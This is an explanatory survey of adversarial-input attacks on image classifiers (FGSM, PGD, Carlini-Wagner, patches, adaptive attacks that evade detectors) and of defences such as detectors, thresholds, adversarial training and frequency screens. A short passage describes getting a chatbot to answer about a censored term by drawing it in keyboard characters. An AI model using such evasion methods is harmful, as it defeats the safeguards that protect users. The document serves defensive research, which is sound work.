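# Data Feature Analysis as a Defence Against Adversarial Inputs

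## Adversarial inputs and where a defence can act

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, or built from scratch, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can lead a vision system to read it as a speed limit sign. Data feature analysis is a group of defences that measure properties of the input itself, such as how much fine detail an image contains or how predictable the words of a sentence are. The defender then flags, repairs or rejects any input that looks abnormal before anyone uses the model's answer.

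Adversarial inputs predate modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces early cases to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers showed that they could fool the simple classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups each found an effective way to compute adversarial inputs, and Szegedy's group showed that such inputs easily fool deep networks for image classification. Much of the research since then has used images, so the definitions below start with images.

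### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of numbers x and returns a label. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how the network finally arrives at a label. It computes one raw score (a "logit") for each possible label. The softmax function turns these scores into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier returns the label with the highest value. An attacker therefore only needs to raise one wrong label's score just above the right one's.

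Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detection methods, give the usual formal definition. Take a clean input x that the model labels correctly. An altered version x' is adversarial if

||x' − x|| ≤ ε  and  f(x') ≠ f(x).

The difference x' − x is the perturbation, and ε (epsilon) is the largest perturbation size the experiment allows. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog and claim success. An attack is targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

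The double bars stand for a distance, and researchers use three. L0 counts how many pixels changed. L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single number, so a limit on L∞ lets an attacker change every pixel as long as no pixel changes by much. Carlini and Wagner say that none of the three perfectly measures what people see as similar.

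### Why small changes are enough

A toy example shows how a perturbation this small can matter. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of its 1,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and returns "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. It gives an image a total of +0.5 and returns "cat". An attacker can change each input by at most 0.1. She lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but all 1,000 together lower it by 1.0, from +0.5 to −0.5, so the classifier returns "dog". A change just above 0.05 per input would have been enough.

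Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically move by about 0.03 (0.001 times the square root of 1,000). Flipping the label would take a shift about sixteen times as large. The damage therefore comes from coordinating the changes, and data feature analysis is based on the hope that this coordination leaves traces that ordinary noise does not.

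This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The score shifts by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The perturbation's effect therefore grows with n, which is large for images, while its L∞ size stays at ε. The same method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep image network, gave to a photograph, using an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

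Goodfellow and colleagues held that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around any given input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by tracing exactly where a network's output stops being a straight-line function of its input. Clean images and their adversarial versions lay in different linear pieces, and the output bent more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The toy linear case proves that having many inputs is sufficient for the effect, but it probably does not capture everything that happens inside a deep network, even though attacks derived from it work well there.

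### The attacks that later experiments use

The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, carries the toy recipe over to any network. The attacker starts from the loss L, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is for the correct label y. The gradient of the loss tells her, for each input, which direction makes the answer worse, and she moves every input by ε in that direction:

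x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

FGSM takes only one step, so it needs very little compute. It is also a rather weak test. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recounts that later work found FGSM underestimates how badly a model can fail in the worst case.

Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead of one large one. After each step, the attacker recomputes the gradient and brings any number that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. She usually starts from a random point inside the allowed region and may restart several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients will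 do much better. Their evidence is experimental, and they say it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls PGD the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the 2016 paper by those two researchers, turns the question round and looks for the smallest perturbation that works. In its L2 form the attacker minimises

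||x' − x||² + c · ℓ(x'),

where ℓ measures how far the target label's raw score still trails the best of the others, and the constant c sets how much that matters against the size of the change. A further setting, κ (kappa), makes the attacker keep going until the wrong label leads by a chosen margin. With κ at zero the result only just crosses the line; with a high κ the model gives the wrong label with great confidence, at the price of a larger perturbation. Both kinds turn up in tests of input screens (checks that flag, repair or reject an input before the model's answer is used), and a screen that copes with one may not cope with the other.

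A patch is a visible pattern confined to one region of an image, such as a printed sticker. The limit on the size of pixel changes does not apply to it, so the attacker can alter that region as heavily as she likes. Vassilev and colleagues describe two well-known cases: printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face-recognition system or pass for someone else, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Such patterns have to work despite changes of distance, angle and lighting, which makes them harder to produce than edits to an image file, but the attacker needs no access to the file.

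Text fits the formula even less well, because a word can't be changed by 0.007. Attackers instead swap characters or words, or write an input from scratch, and with a chatbot they often want a forbidden answer rather than a wrong label. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack that draws a forbidden term as a picture made of keyboard characters, which the chatbot answers even though it censors the plain word. For text, a "small" change has to mean something like one that keeps the same meaning, and no single number measures that.

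### Where a defence can act

All of these attacks are evasion attacks, in which the attacker controls only the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds altered examples to the training data so that the trained model is faulty. One type of poisoning, the backdoor, is easy to confuse with a patch attack. The attacker puts a small mark on some training images and gives them a false label, so that the model learns to respond to the mark, and then shows the same mark to the trained model. An adversarial patch differs in that it works on a model nobody has tampered with. Data feature analysis, as the term is used here, deals with evasion, and poisoning needs its own defences, such as cleaning the training data.

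Against evasion a defender can step in on the input, inside the model, or in training.

A defence that acts on the input examines or alters x before the model's answer is used. The defender can repair the input, for instance by smoothing away fine noise, and pass the cleaned version to the model. She can also flag the input for a person to look at, or reject it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes rejection as the classifier refusing to give a label. None of this changes the model's weights, so it is open to someone who rents a model from another company and cannot see inside it. Aldahdooh and colleagues point out that any filter that removes a perturbation also slightly distorts the rest of the image.

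Inside the model, the defender works on the values the network computes between input and answer. In their survey, Aldahdooh and colleagues describe "feature denoising", in which extra filters clean up the output of some or all layers. This requires full access to the network, and they consider the method slow to build because the network must be trained end to end.

A defence can act during training. The most common method is adversarial training, which adds adversarial inputs with their correct labels to the training data.

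A repair succeeds if the model gives the altered image the same label as the clean one, whereas a detector only has to identify whether the input is adversarial, which it can do correctly without anyone knowing the true label. Aldahdooh and colleagues see a use for detectors even alongside a robust model, because if that model and an ordinary one disagree about an image, the operator would want to know whether an attack is the reason.

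### Detection rate, false alarm rate and the threshold

Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags. The false alarm rate, which many papers call the false positive rate, is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful adversarial inputs, those that fool the model, in the detection rate. Papers that also count failed attacks can report a different detection rate for the same detector.

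Neither number means much alone, because most screens compute a score for how abnormal an input looks and flag everything above a threshold, and the defender chooses the threshold. Take an invented screen that scores inputs from 0 to 100:

| Flag every score above | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 98% | 30% |
| 50 | 85% | 8% |
| 80 | 50% | 1% |

The screen is the same in all three rows. Lowering its threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs, and raising it does the reverse. A screen that flags every input has a detection rate of 100% but is useless, because its false alarm rate is also 100%.

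The number of false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day and 100 of them are adversarial. With the threshold at 50, the hypothetical screen catches 85 attacks and also flags 7,992 clean images. At 80, it catches 50 attacks and flags 999 clean images, so about 95% of the flagged images are still clean.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt two learning-based detectors that other researchers had trained on adversarial inputs. On MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits, the detectors caught about 98% of the adversarial inputs. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, they could catch 70% only with a false alarm rate of 40%. Flagging 40% of all inputs at random would have caught 40% of the attacks, so the detectors were 30 percentage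 points better than chance. Their inventors had not claimed that they would work on CIFAR-10, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to distrust detection rates measured only on handwritten digits.

### What the attacker knows

A detection rate also depends on the attacker, and it helps to distinguish the attacker's knowledge of the model from their knowledge of the screen.

*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, lists four things that can be known about a model: its training data, the features it uses, the learning algorithm and the learned parameters. A white-box attacker knows all four and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, but recent black-box methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack that, and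 rely on transferability, the tendency of an adversarial input for one model to fool others. Real attackers may use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues report a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. Their creators had used cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimisation.

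Attackers also differ in how much they know about the screen, and most later work follows the three levels set out in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper. An uninformed attacker (their "zero-knowledge adversary") targets the model without knowing that a screen exists. An attacker with partial knowledge knows what type of screen is in place and how the defender built it, but has neither the finished screen nor the exact data used to build it. An informed attacker ("perfect-knowledge") knows the screen and its exact settings, and designs inputs to get past both the screen and the model, which papers call an adaptive attack.

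An attacker with white-box access to the classifier can still be uninformed about the screen. She may have every weight of the classifier and run PGD on it for hours, but she won't try to evade a screen she doesn't know exists. A paper can therefore truthfully report a high detection rate against "strong white-box attacks" even though no one has tried to evade the screen.

Carlini and Wagner test each of the three levels of attacker knowledge differently. For the uninformed attacker, they run a strong attack on the classifier alone and see how many of the results the detector flags. For the informed attacker, they write a new loss function that rewards fooling the classifier and evading the detector at once. They stress that the choice of this function matters a great deal, since the obvious choice often makes a detector look much stronger than it is. For the attacker with partial knowledge,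 they train a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality, attack it, and check whether the results carry over to the real system. This last test is only worth running when the uninformed attack has failed and the informed one has succeeded, because an attacker who succeeds without knowing about the detector does not need to know more, and one who fails with full knowledge will also fail with partial knowledge.

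## What counts as data feature analysis, and what counts as learning-based

Data feature analysis measures an input, scores how unusual the measurement is, and acts on the input if the score crosses a threshold. An informed attacker designs her inputs around these steps. A learning-based defence relies on training either the protected model or a separate detector. A defence can fit both descriptions, because "data feature" describes what the defender inspects and "learning-based" describes how she reaches a decision.

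### From a measurement to a decision

The measurement is a function φ (phi) that takes an input x and returns one or more numbers. The score s condenses them into a single number that rises as the input looks more abnormal. The defender chooses a threshold τ (tau) and flags, repairs or rejects the input if

s(φ(x)) > τ.

Suppose φ is the average brightness difference between neighbouring pixels, and the score is φ itself. Four pixels in a row from a clear sky have the values 0.50, 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56, so φ is 0.02. An attacker raises the first and third pixels by 0.03 and lowers the other two by 0.03, which gives 0.53, 0.49, 0.57 and 0.53. The differences are now 0.04, 0.08 and 0.04, and φ is about 0.053. With τ at 0.04, the screen flags the altered row and passes the clean one. It would also flag a clean photograph of gravel, where neighbouring pixels differ a lot. It would miss an attacker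 who raised all four pixels by 0.03, because the differences would stay the same.

In practice, screens usually measure more than one property of an input. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) computes 51 numbers for each image. That is too many thresholds to set sensibly by hand, so it trains a small classifier to turn the numbers into a verdict. Defences that look only at the input usually come to use learning in this way.

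A defender can choose τ without having seen a single attack. Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, give a recipe that works for any score. Collect the scores of n clean inputs and sort them from lowest to highest. Decide on a tolerable false alarm rate α, and set τ to the score at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 clean images and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new clean image then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it. This guarantee holds only if the new images come from the same source as the 999. A road camera calibrated in summer may raise far more false alarms in its first snowfall. The method also doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate, which depends on how high attacked images score.

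Yun and colleagues use separate images to build the score and to set the threshold. A detector tends to score the images it was built on as more normal than new ones, so a threshold based on them would be too low for new images.

A filter that repairs inputs counts as data feature analysis if a measurement controls it. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe one by Liang and colleagues that adapts its noise reduction to the image's entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values are. Other defences apply the same filter to every image. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, a survey by Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020), describes one that compresses images as JPEG files before the model processes them. Such a filter does not count, because it has no score or threshold and so alters inputs without analysing them.

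The definition also assumes that the defender judges one input at a time. A black-box attacker often sends many nearly identical images while searching for one that works, and some defences look for that pattern. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) describes two, Stateful Detection and Blacklight, which check whether each query is suspiciously similar to earlier ones. Both measure inputs, but they measure similarity across a series of queries, and every image in the series may look normal on its own. The defender also has to store information about past queries, which Wu and colleagues consider a large overhead.

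### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the clearest case of a learning-based defence because it does not measure incoming inputs. In the basic version that Machado and colleagues describe, the trainer adds correctly labelled adversarial images to the training set once, then retrains the model.

The basic version has a weakness. The trainer made the altered images against the old model, and the retrained model may have new weak spots that they do not cover. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 paper, which also introduced the PGD experiments described earlier, therefore has the trainer keep attacking the model as it changes. The formula is

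min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the perturbation, y for the correct label, L for the loss, and E for the average over training examples. The inner max is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation of size at most ε that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible. The outer min is the trainer's problem of adjusting the weights so that the average loss on these worst cases is as low as possible. In practice nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it by running PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights using the results.

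The inner problem has an exact answer for the toy classifier in the previous section. The worst perturbation lowers the total by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which came to 1.0. The cat image's total was +0.5, so adversarial training would treat it as a mistake, even though the classifier labels the clean image correctly. Doubling every weight would not help, because it would also double the attacker's effect. The trainer has to raise the total relative to the sum of the absolute weights, for instance by moving weight onto the inputs that differ most between cats and dogs.

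If the trainer uses ten PGD steps per image, she computes ten gradients for the attack and one for the update, so each training step takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

Adversarial training can greatly improve accuracy under attack. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that labelled 89.11% of clean images correctly. A PGD attack with an L∞ limit of 8 on the 0 to 255 brightness scale reduced this to 0.78%. With the same limit, Mądry and colleagues' larger, adversarially trained network still labelled 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, and 87.3% of clean ones. Researchers have since trained more robust networks, but this early result shows that adversarial training reduces errors under attack without eliminating them. A model that mislabels about half of the attacked images still leaves many for a screen to catch.

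Yun and colleagues rank adversarial training among the strongest defences in experiments, but add that it can lower accuracy on clean data. Huang, Zhang and Song (2024), in *A Novel Adversarial Example Detection Method Based on Frequency Domain Reconstruction*, say that this loss limits the practical use of adversarial training. Machado and colleagues object that the protection depends on the attack used in training, and that covering many attacks requires generating many more images. They still called the version that uses PGD the most promising defence of its time, because it had withstood several kinds of attack. Some early adversarially trained models also failed against perturbations transferred from other networks. Aldahdooh and colleagues recount that Tramèr and colleagues responded by adding such perturbations to the training data.

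### Detectors that read the network's activations

Training can also produce a separate detector. The most direct approach is to train a second network to tell clean images from attacked ones, using many labelled examples of each. Machado and colleagues describe one such detector, by Gong and colleagues, which takes only pixels as input.

Other detectors examine activations, the numbers that each layer of the protected network computes. The reasoning is that a perturbation that is tiny in the pixels must become large somewhere in the network to change the label. Metzen and colleagues, for example, attached small detector networks to the hidden layers of a classifier and trained them on attacked images.

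Two well-known activation measurements use geometry. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it. If points lie along a line, doubling the radius around one of them takes in twice as many neighbours. On a flat sheet it takes in four times as many, and in a region of d dimensions 2ᵈ times as many. LID estimates d for the area around a single input. The detector finds the k reference images whose activations are closest to those of x, and records their distances in order, from r₁ to r_k. The usual estimate is

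LID(x) = −1 / [ average of log(rᵢ / r_k) ].

If four neighbours lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. If they lie at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. Neighbours typically crowd near the outer edge in high-dimensional regions because most of the volume lies far from the centre. Wu and colleagues report that Ma and colleagues, who proposed the detector, described adversarial regions as having a higher LID than clean ones. One intuitive explanation is that natural images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible activations, and an attack pushes the image off that surface.

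The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's activations z lie from the centre μ of a class, relative to how much that class normally varies:

D(z) = √[ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) ].

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary in each direction and how they vary together. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and that for clean cat images the first typically varies by 1 and the second by 0.1, independently of each other. An image that differs from the average by 1 in the first activation has a distance of 1, which is normal for a cat image. If it differs by 1 in the second activation instead, its distance is 10, which is highly unusual, even though the straight-line distance is the same. Lee and colleagues based a detector on this measurement and, according to Aldahdooh and colleagues, intended it for both adversarial inputs and images unlike anything in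 the training data.

Both detectors need access to the network's internals. Huang and colleagues note that LID detection depends on detailed knowledge of the model's structure and settings, and that it works less well on adversarial inputs from other attacks. Yun and colleagues list LID as needing both attacked training data and a nearest-neighbour search.

Their own detector shows that an activation detector does not need examples of attacks. They first compared clean images with altered copies, some harmlessly transformed and some attacked, and recorded how much the difference grew from layer to layer. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the growth exceeded the harmless range at some layer in about 88% of attacked copies and under 4% of harmless ones. On average, a single step between two layers accounted for about 70% of the total growth in the attacked copies.

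A deployed detector never has the clean copy for comparison, so these figures are not detection rates. Yun and colleagues therefore train small networks, on clean images alone, to reconstruct the activations of earlier layers from those of the last layer. The first score rises if the reconstruction fails badly at just a few layers. The second measures how much the model's output changes when the image is altered slightly, relative to how much its activations change. The detector combines the two scores.

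### Four questions that draw the boundary

The learning-based defences covered so far include one method that inspects nothing, one detector that inspects pixels and several that inspect activations. They differ in what they examine, whether they are fitted to data, whether that data includes attacks, and whether they change the protected model.

Who can use a defence depends largely on whether it examines the raw input or the network's internals, since someone who rents a model cannot read its activations. Feature squeezing, which compares the model's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, falls in between because it needs the model's output scores but not its internals. It counts as data feature analysis if one treats the change in output as the measurement φ and the model as the measuring instrument.

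The difference between data feature analysis and learning-based detection is one of degree, because nearly every defence fits something to data, even if only a threshold. A frequency screen may fit one number. Yang and colleagues train classifiers with between 1,000 and 30,000 parameters, and say that conventional deep detectors have around a million. Larger detectors can generally pick up subtler patterns, but it is harder to explain why they flagged a particular image.

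It matters more whether the defender fits the detector to attacks or only to clean inputs. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, cite a detector that did well on the attacks its designers had assumed and poorly on an unfamiliar one. Fitting only to clean inputs avoids part of this problem, but the designer may still have chosen the measurement after looking at known attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe a detector by Hendrycks and colleagues that learns only from clean images. It uses principal component analysis, which ranks by importance the directions in which images vary, and flags images with unusual variation in the least important directions. Its designers chose that measurement because they had observed such variation in adversarial images, so a new attack without this trait could evade the detector.

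Whether a defence learns from attacked images does not determine whether it changes the protected model. Gong and colleagues' detector learns from attacked images and leaves the classifier unchanged. Grosse and colleagues also learned from attacked images, but they retrained the classifier itself with an extra label meaning "adversarial". Pang and colleagues' detector, which Aldahdooh and colleagues list among those that need no attacked images, also requires retraining the classifier, so that clean and attacked inputs become easier to tell apart. An operator who has already tested and certified a model may rule out a defence because it requires retraining.

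Here are the answers for six typical defences:

| Defence | What it examines | What the defender fits | Does she fit it to attacks? | Does the protected model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed frequency threshold | Raw input | One threshold | No, only clean inputs | No |
| Hand-made features with a trained classifier | Raw input | A small classifier | Yes | No |
| Feature squeezing | The model's answers to the input and to simplified copies | One threshold | No, only clean inputs | No |
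| Autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce clean inputs) | Raw input, sometimes also the model's answers | A whole network and a threshold | No, only clean inputs | No |
| Activation detector | The network's internals | Reference data and a detector | Yes for LID, no for the detector by Yun and colleagues | Usually not |
| Adversarial training | Nothing when an input arrives | The protected model itself | Yes | Yes |

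The column on what a defence examines shows whether it is data feature analysis, and the two columns on fitting show how far it is learning-based. FeatureLens is fully both, because its 51 measurements come from the raw image, and a classifier trained on clean and attacked images makes the decision. The autoencoder is also both, because it scores the input by how badly a trained network reproduces it. A fixed frequency threshold is data feature analysis with almost no learning. An activation detector is learning-based but not data feature analysis, because it measures the network's activations rather than the input. Adversarial training measures nothing, so it can't be data feature analysis.

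A defence presented as "feature-based" in a comparison with "learning-based" ones may still contain a classifier trained on PGD images. If it does, it may share the main weakness of a learned detector, which is poor performance on attacks missing from its training data.

In data feature analysis, a "feature" is a property of the input that someone can name, such as the share of fine detail, but in deep learning the word often means an activation. Wu and colleagues use "feature" to mean activation in one part of their survey, and their list of detectors that work by differences in features includes some that read hidden layers and one that examines an image's frequencies. A detector described as "feature-based" may therefore analyse only activations and never the input directly.

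### How surveys divide the field

There is no standard way to classify these defences. Wu and colleagues complain that surveys of different defences use "totally different and rather diverse taxonomies", and they propose sorting by stage of the model's life cycle: before training, during training, after training, at deployment and at inference, when the model answers queries. Adversarial training belongs to the training stage, and every input screen belongs to the inference stage. This division is useful for planning because defenders can see what they still control at each stage, which at inference is only the inputs.

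However, we can learn little about how a screen works from Wu and colleagues' stages, and their finer headings overlap. MagNet, an autoencoder defence, appears under three of these headings because it cleans inputs, tests whether an input resembles clean data, and tests whether the model's predictions are consistent.

The distinction between input-based and model-based defences comes closest to capturing what a defence examines, but surveys disagree about what "model-based" means. Yang and colleagues call a detector model-based if it uses the protected network's activations, gradients or outputs. Huang and colleagues reserve the term for defences that change the network's parameters, such as adversarial training, and call everything that removes perturbations or detects adversarial inputs "input sample-based". A LID detector is therefore model-based under the first definition and input-based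 under the second. Yang and colleagues do not quite follow their own definition, since they list ENAD as input-based even though it combines LID with Mahalanobis distance, both of which are normally computed from a network's activations.

Huang and colleagues further divide detectors into those that transform the input, those that use statistics of its features and those that monitor the network's behaviour. They place LID under feature statistics, along with a detector that masks pixels and checks how the labels change. This category is based on the detectors' mathematics and doesn't show whether someone without access to the model could run them.

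A related distinction, between data-based and model-based defences, appears in work on computer networks. In *RobEns*, Alkadi, Al-Ahmadi and Ben Ismail (2024) protect software that looks for intrusions in traffic from internet-connected devices. They combine feature squeezing, which they count as data-based, with adversarial training, which they count as model-based. Their best accuracy under attack was 100%, but they tested only black-box attackers. The distinction is useful here because it identifies defences that act in different places and can therefore be combined. It does not show whether a data-based defence has learned from attacks.

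The terms reactive and proactive are the most confusing because papers define them differently. In Machado and colleagues' survey, a proactive defence makes the model classify adversarial images correctly, and a reactive defence detects them before they reach the model. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which reactive defences deal with adversarial inputs after the model is built, and proactive ones make the model robust beforehand. Miller and colleagues call a defence proactive if the defender sets it up without specific knowledge of the attacker's strategy. A detector fitted only to clean inputs is therefore reactive by Machado and colleagues' definition but proactive by Miller and colleagues'. Adversarial training is harder to classify under Miller and colleagues' definition because it prepares the model in advance but uses a particular attack to do so.

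Each version draws a useful distinction. Machado and colleagues separate defences that give a correct answer from those that withhold one, and Miller and colleagues separate general protection from protection against a known threat. But none of the versions classifies defences by what they examine, and the same operation can fit both of Machado and colleagues' categories. Reducing the number of colour levels in an image is part of feature squeezing, which they call reactive because it detects attacks. Guo and colleagues used the same reduction to clean images so that the model would classify them correctly, which fits the definition of proactive.

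Machado and colleagues also sort defences by technique, and they put adversarial training under "gradient masking". Gradient masking makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker who follows them, without necessarily removing the errors the attacker is looking for. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the two separately. This seems better, since adversarial training aims to correct the model's answers, and a model that only hides its gradients can still be fooled by inputs crafted on a substitute model.

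Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, distinguish guards from defence by design. As Aldahdooh and colleagues summarise it, a guard builds precautions around the model without interacting with it, while defence by design acts on the model's architecture or training data. This distinction depends largely on whether the protected model changes, and it suits an operator who cannot retrain. It also fits Serban and colleagues' view that security concerns the whole system and not only the algorithm. The drawback is that it classes all detectors as guards, even though a frequency screen needs nothing from the model and a LID detector needs its activations.

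Aldahdooh and colleagues, following earlier surveys, divide detectors into supervised and unsupervised. A supervised detector uses adversarial inputs in its design or training, and an unsupervised one uses only clean data. They class Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector as supervised, meaning that attacks were used somewhere in its construction, even though its class centres can be computed from clean images alone. This is probably the most useful of the divisions for predicting how a detector will cope with a new attack. But it puts a detector based on image statistics in the same group as LID, and it doesn't cover adversarial training, which is not a detector.

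Miller and colleagues draw a distinction that most other surveys lack, between detectors that start from an explicit "no attack" hypothesis and those that do not. The first kind models clean inputs and measures how badly a new input fits. It can therefore attach a probability to its decision, much as the threshold recipe above fixes a false alarm rate in advance. A network trained to separate clean from attacked images has no such model, and its output for an input unlike either group is hard to interpret.

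Recent surveys have not settled which defences count as data feature analysis and which as learning-based. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists three detectors, including ADNet and SafetyNet, under "model modification", alongside methods that retrain the classifier. Yet it describes ADNet as an independent module that is not tied to any specific model. A reader going by the heading would wrongly conclude that ADNet requires changing the protected network.

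*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a preprint posted in July and not yet peer-reviewed, proposes eight categories of defence. Seven are based on training, architecture, uncertainty, detection, optimization, transformation and information theory, and the eighth is for hybrids. The list is broad enough to include attacks on training data and on privacy, and it makes the variety of methods easy to see. But the categories are named on different principles. "Architecture-based" refers to what the defender changes, "uncertainty-based" to what the defender measures, and "detection-based" to what the defender wants to achieve. As a result, some methods seem to fit two categories. A detector that flags images on which the model is uncertain could be uncertainty-based or detection-based, and feature squeezing could count as transformation or detection. Such methods could be classed as hybrids,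 but that label doesn't specify what a defence examines, learns from or changes.

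## Measuring the statistics of an image

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, because most of the picture is surfaces such as sky, skin or walls, whose brightness changes gradually. Attacks such as FGSM and PGD can disrupt this pattern, because they change each pixel according to the sign of the model's gradient there, which may differ between neighbours. When neighbouring pixels change in opposite directions, the image gains fine variation. A person may not notice it, but a measurement over the whole image can add up thousands of these small differences.

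Take a row of eight pixels whose brightness rises from 100 to 107 on the 0 to 255 scale. Each pixel differs from the next by 1, so the squared differences between neighbours add up to 7. An attacker may change each pixel by 2:

| What the attacker adds | Resulting row | Sum of squared neighbour differences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100, 101, 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107 | 7 |
| +2 and −2 alternately | 102, 99, 104, 101, 106, 103, 108, 105 | 111 |
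| −2 on the left half, +2 on the right half | 98, 99, 100, 101, 106, 107, 108, 109 | 31 |
| +2 everywhere | 102, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107, 108, 109 | 7 |

The three perturbations have the same L∞ and L2 norms. The alternating one raises the sum almost sixteenfold, while adding 2 to every pixel leaves it unchanged. An attacker can therefore use the largest perturbation allowed without changing the sum.

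Whether that helps her depends on the model. Suppose a linear classifier gives these eight pixels weights of +0.01 and −0.01 alternately. The alternating perturbation shifts its total by 8 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.16, but adding 2 to every pixel leaves the total unchanged because the effects cancel. If all eight weights were +0.01, the smooth perturbation would shift the total by 0.16 and the alternating one would leave it unchanged. A screen that looks for fine variation is therefore useful only to the extent that the model reacts to fine variation.

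### Energy by frequency band

Frequency analysis makes "fine variation" precise. It describes a row of pixels as a sum of waves, from slow changes that span the whole row to flicker between one pixel and the next. The discrete Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the row contains:

F(k) = Σₙ x(n) · e^(−2πi·kn/N).

Here x(n) is the value of pixel n, N is the number of pixels, i is the square root of −1, and k is the number of cycles the wave completes across the row. Each F(k) is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives the position of its peaks. The squared magnitude is the wave's energy. For an image, the sum runs over both rows and columns.

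With eight pixels, the finest possible wave alternates up and down from one pixel to the next, making four cycles. The values for k = 5, 6 and 7 mirror those for 3, 2 and 1, and F(0) is the sum of all the pixels. Excluding F(0), about 5% of the clean row's energy is in the finest wave, and the alternating perturbation raises this to 31%. Adding 2 to every pixel changes only F(0), from 828 to 844, and makes the photograph look slightly brighter.

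A frequency screen divides the waves into bands, such as low, middle and high, and computes each band's share of the energy. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a perturbation that spreads its energy evenly stands out most at high frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that perturbations against an ordinarily trained model were spread evenly, and so were richer in high frequencies than natural images. Against an adversarially trained model, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies. This makes it harder to protect such a model with a frequency screen, because the perturbations that still fool the model tend to lie at low frequencies, where the image's own energy can mask them.

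Some researchers assumed that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) calls this a fallacy that arose because most experiments used CIFAR-10, and argues that the frequencies depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds that they also depend on which frequencies the model relies on. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, perturbations still did serious damage with either their high or their low frequencies filtered out. A defender who changes the model or the source of the images should therefore recheck any frequency screen, even if the screen doesn't use the model.

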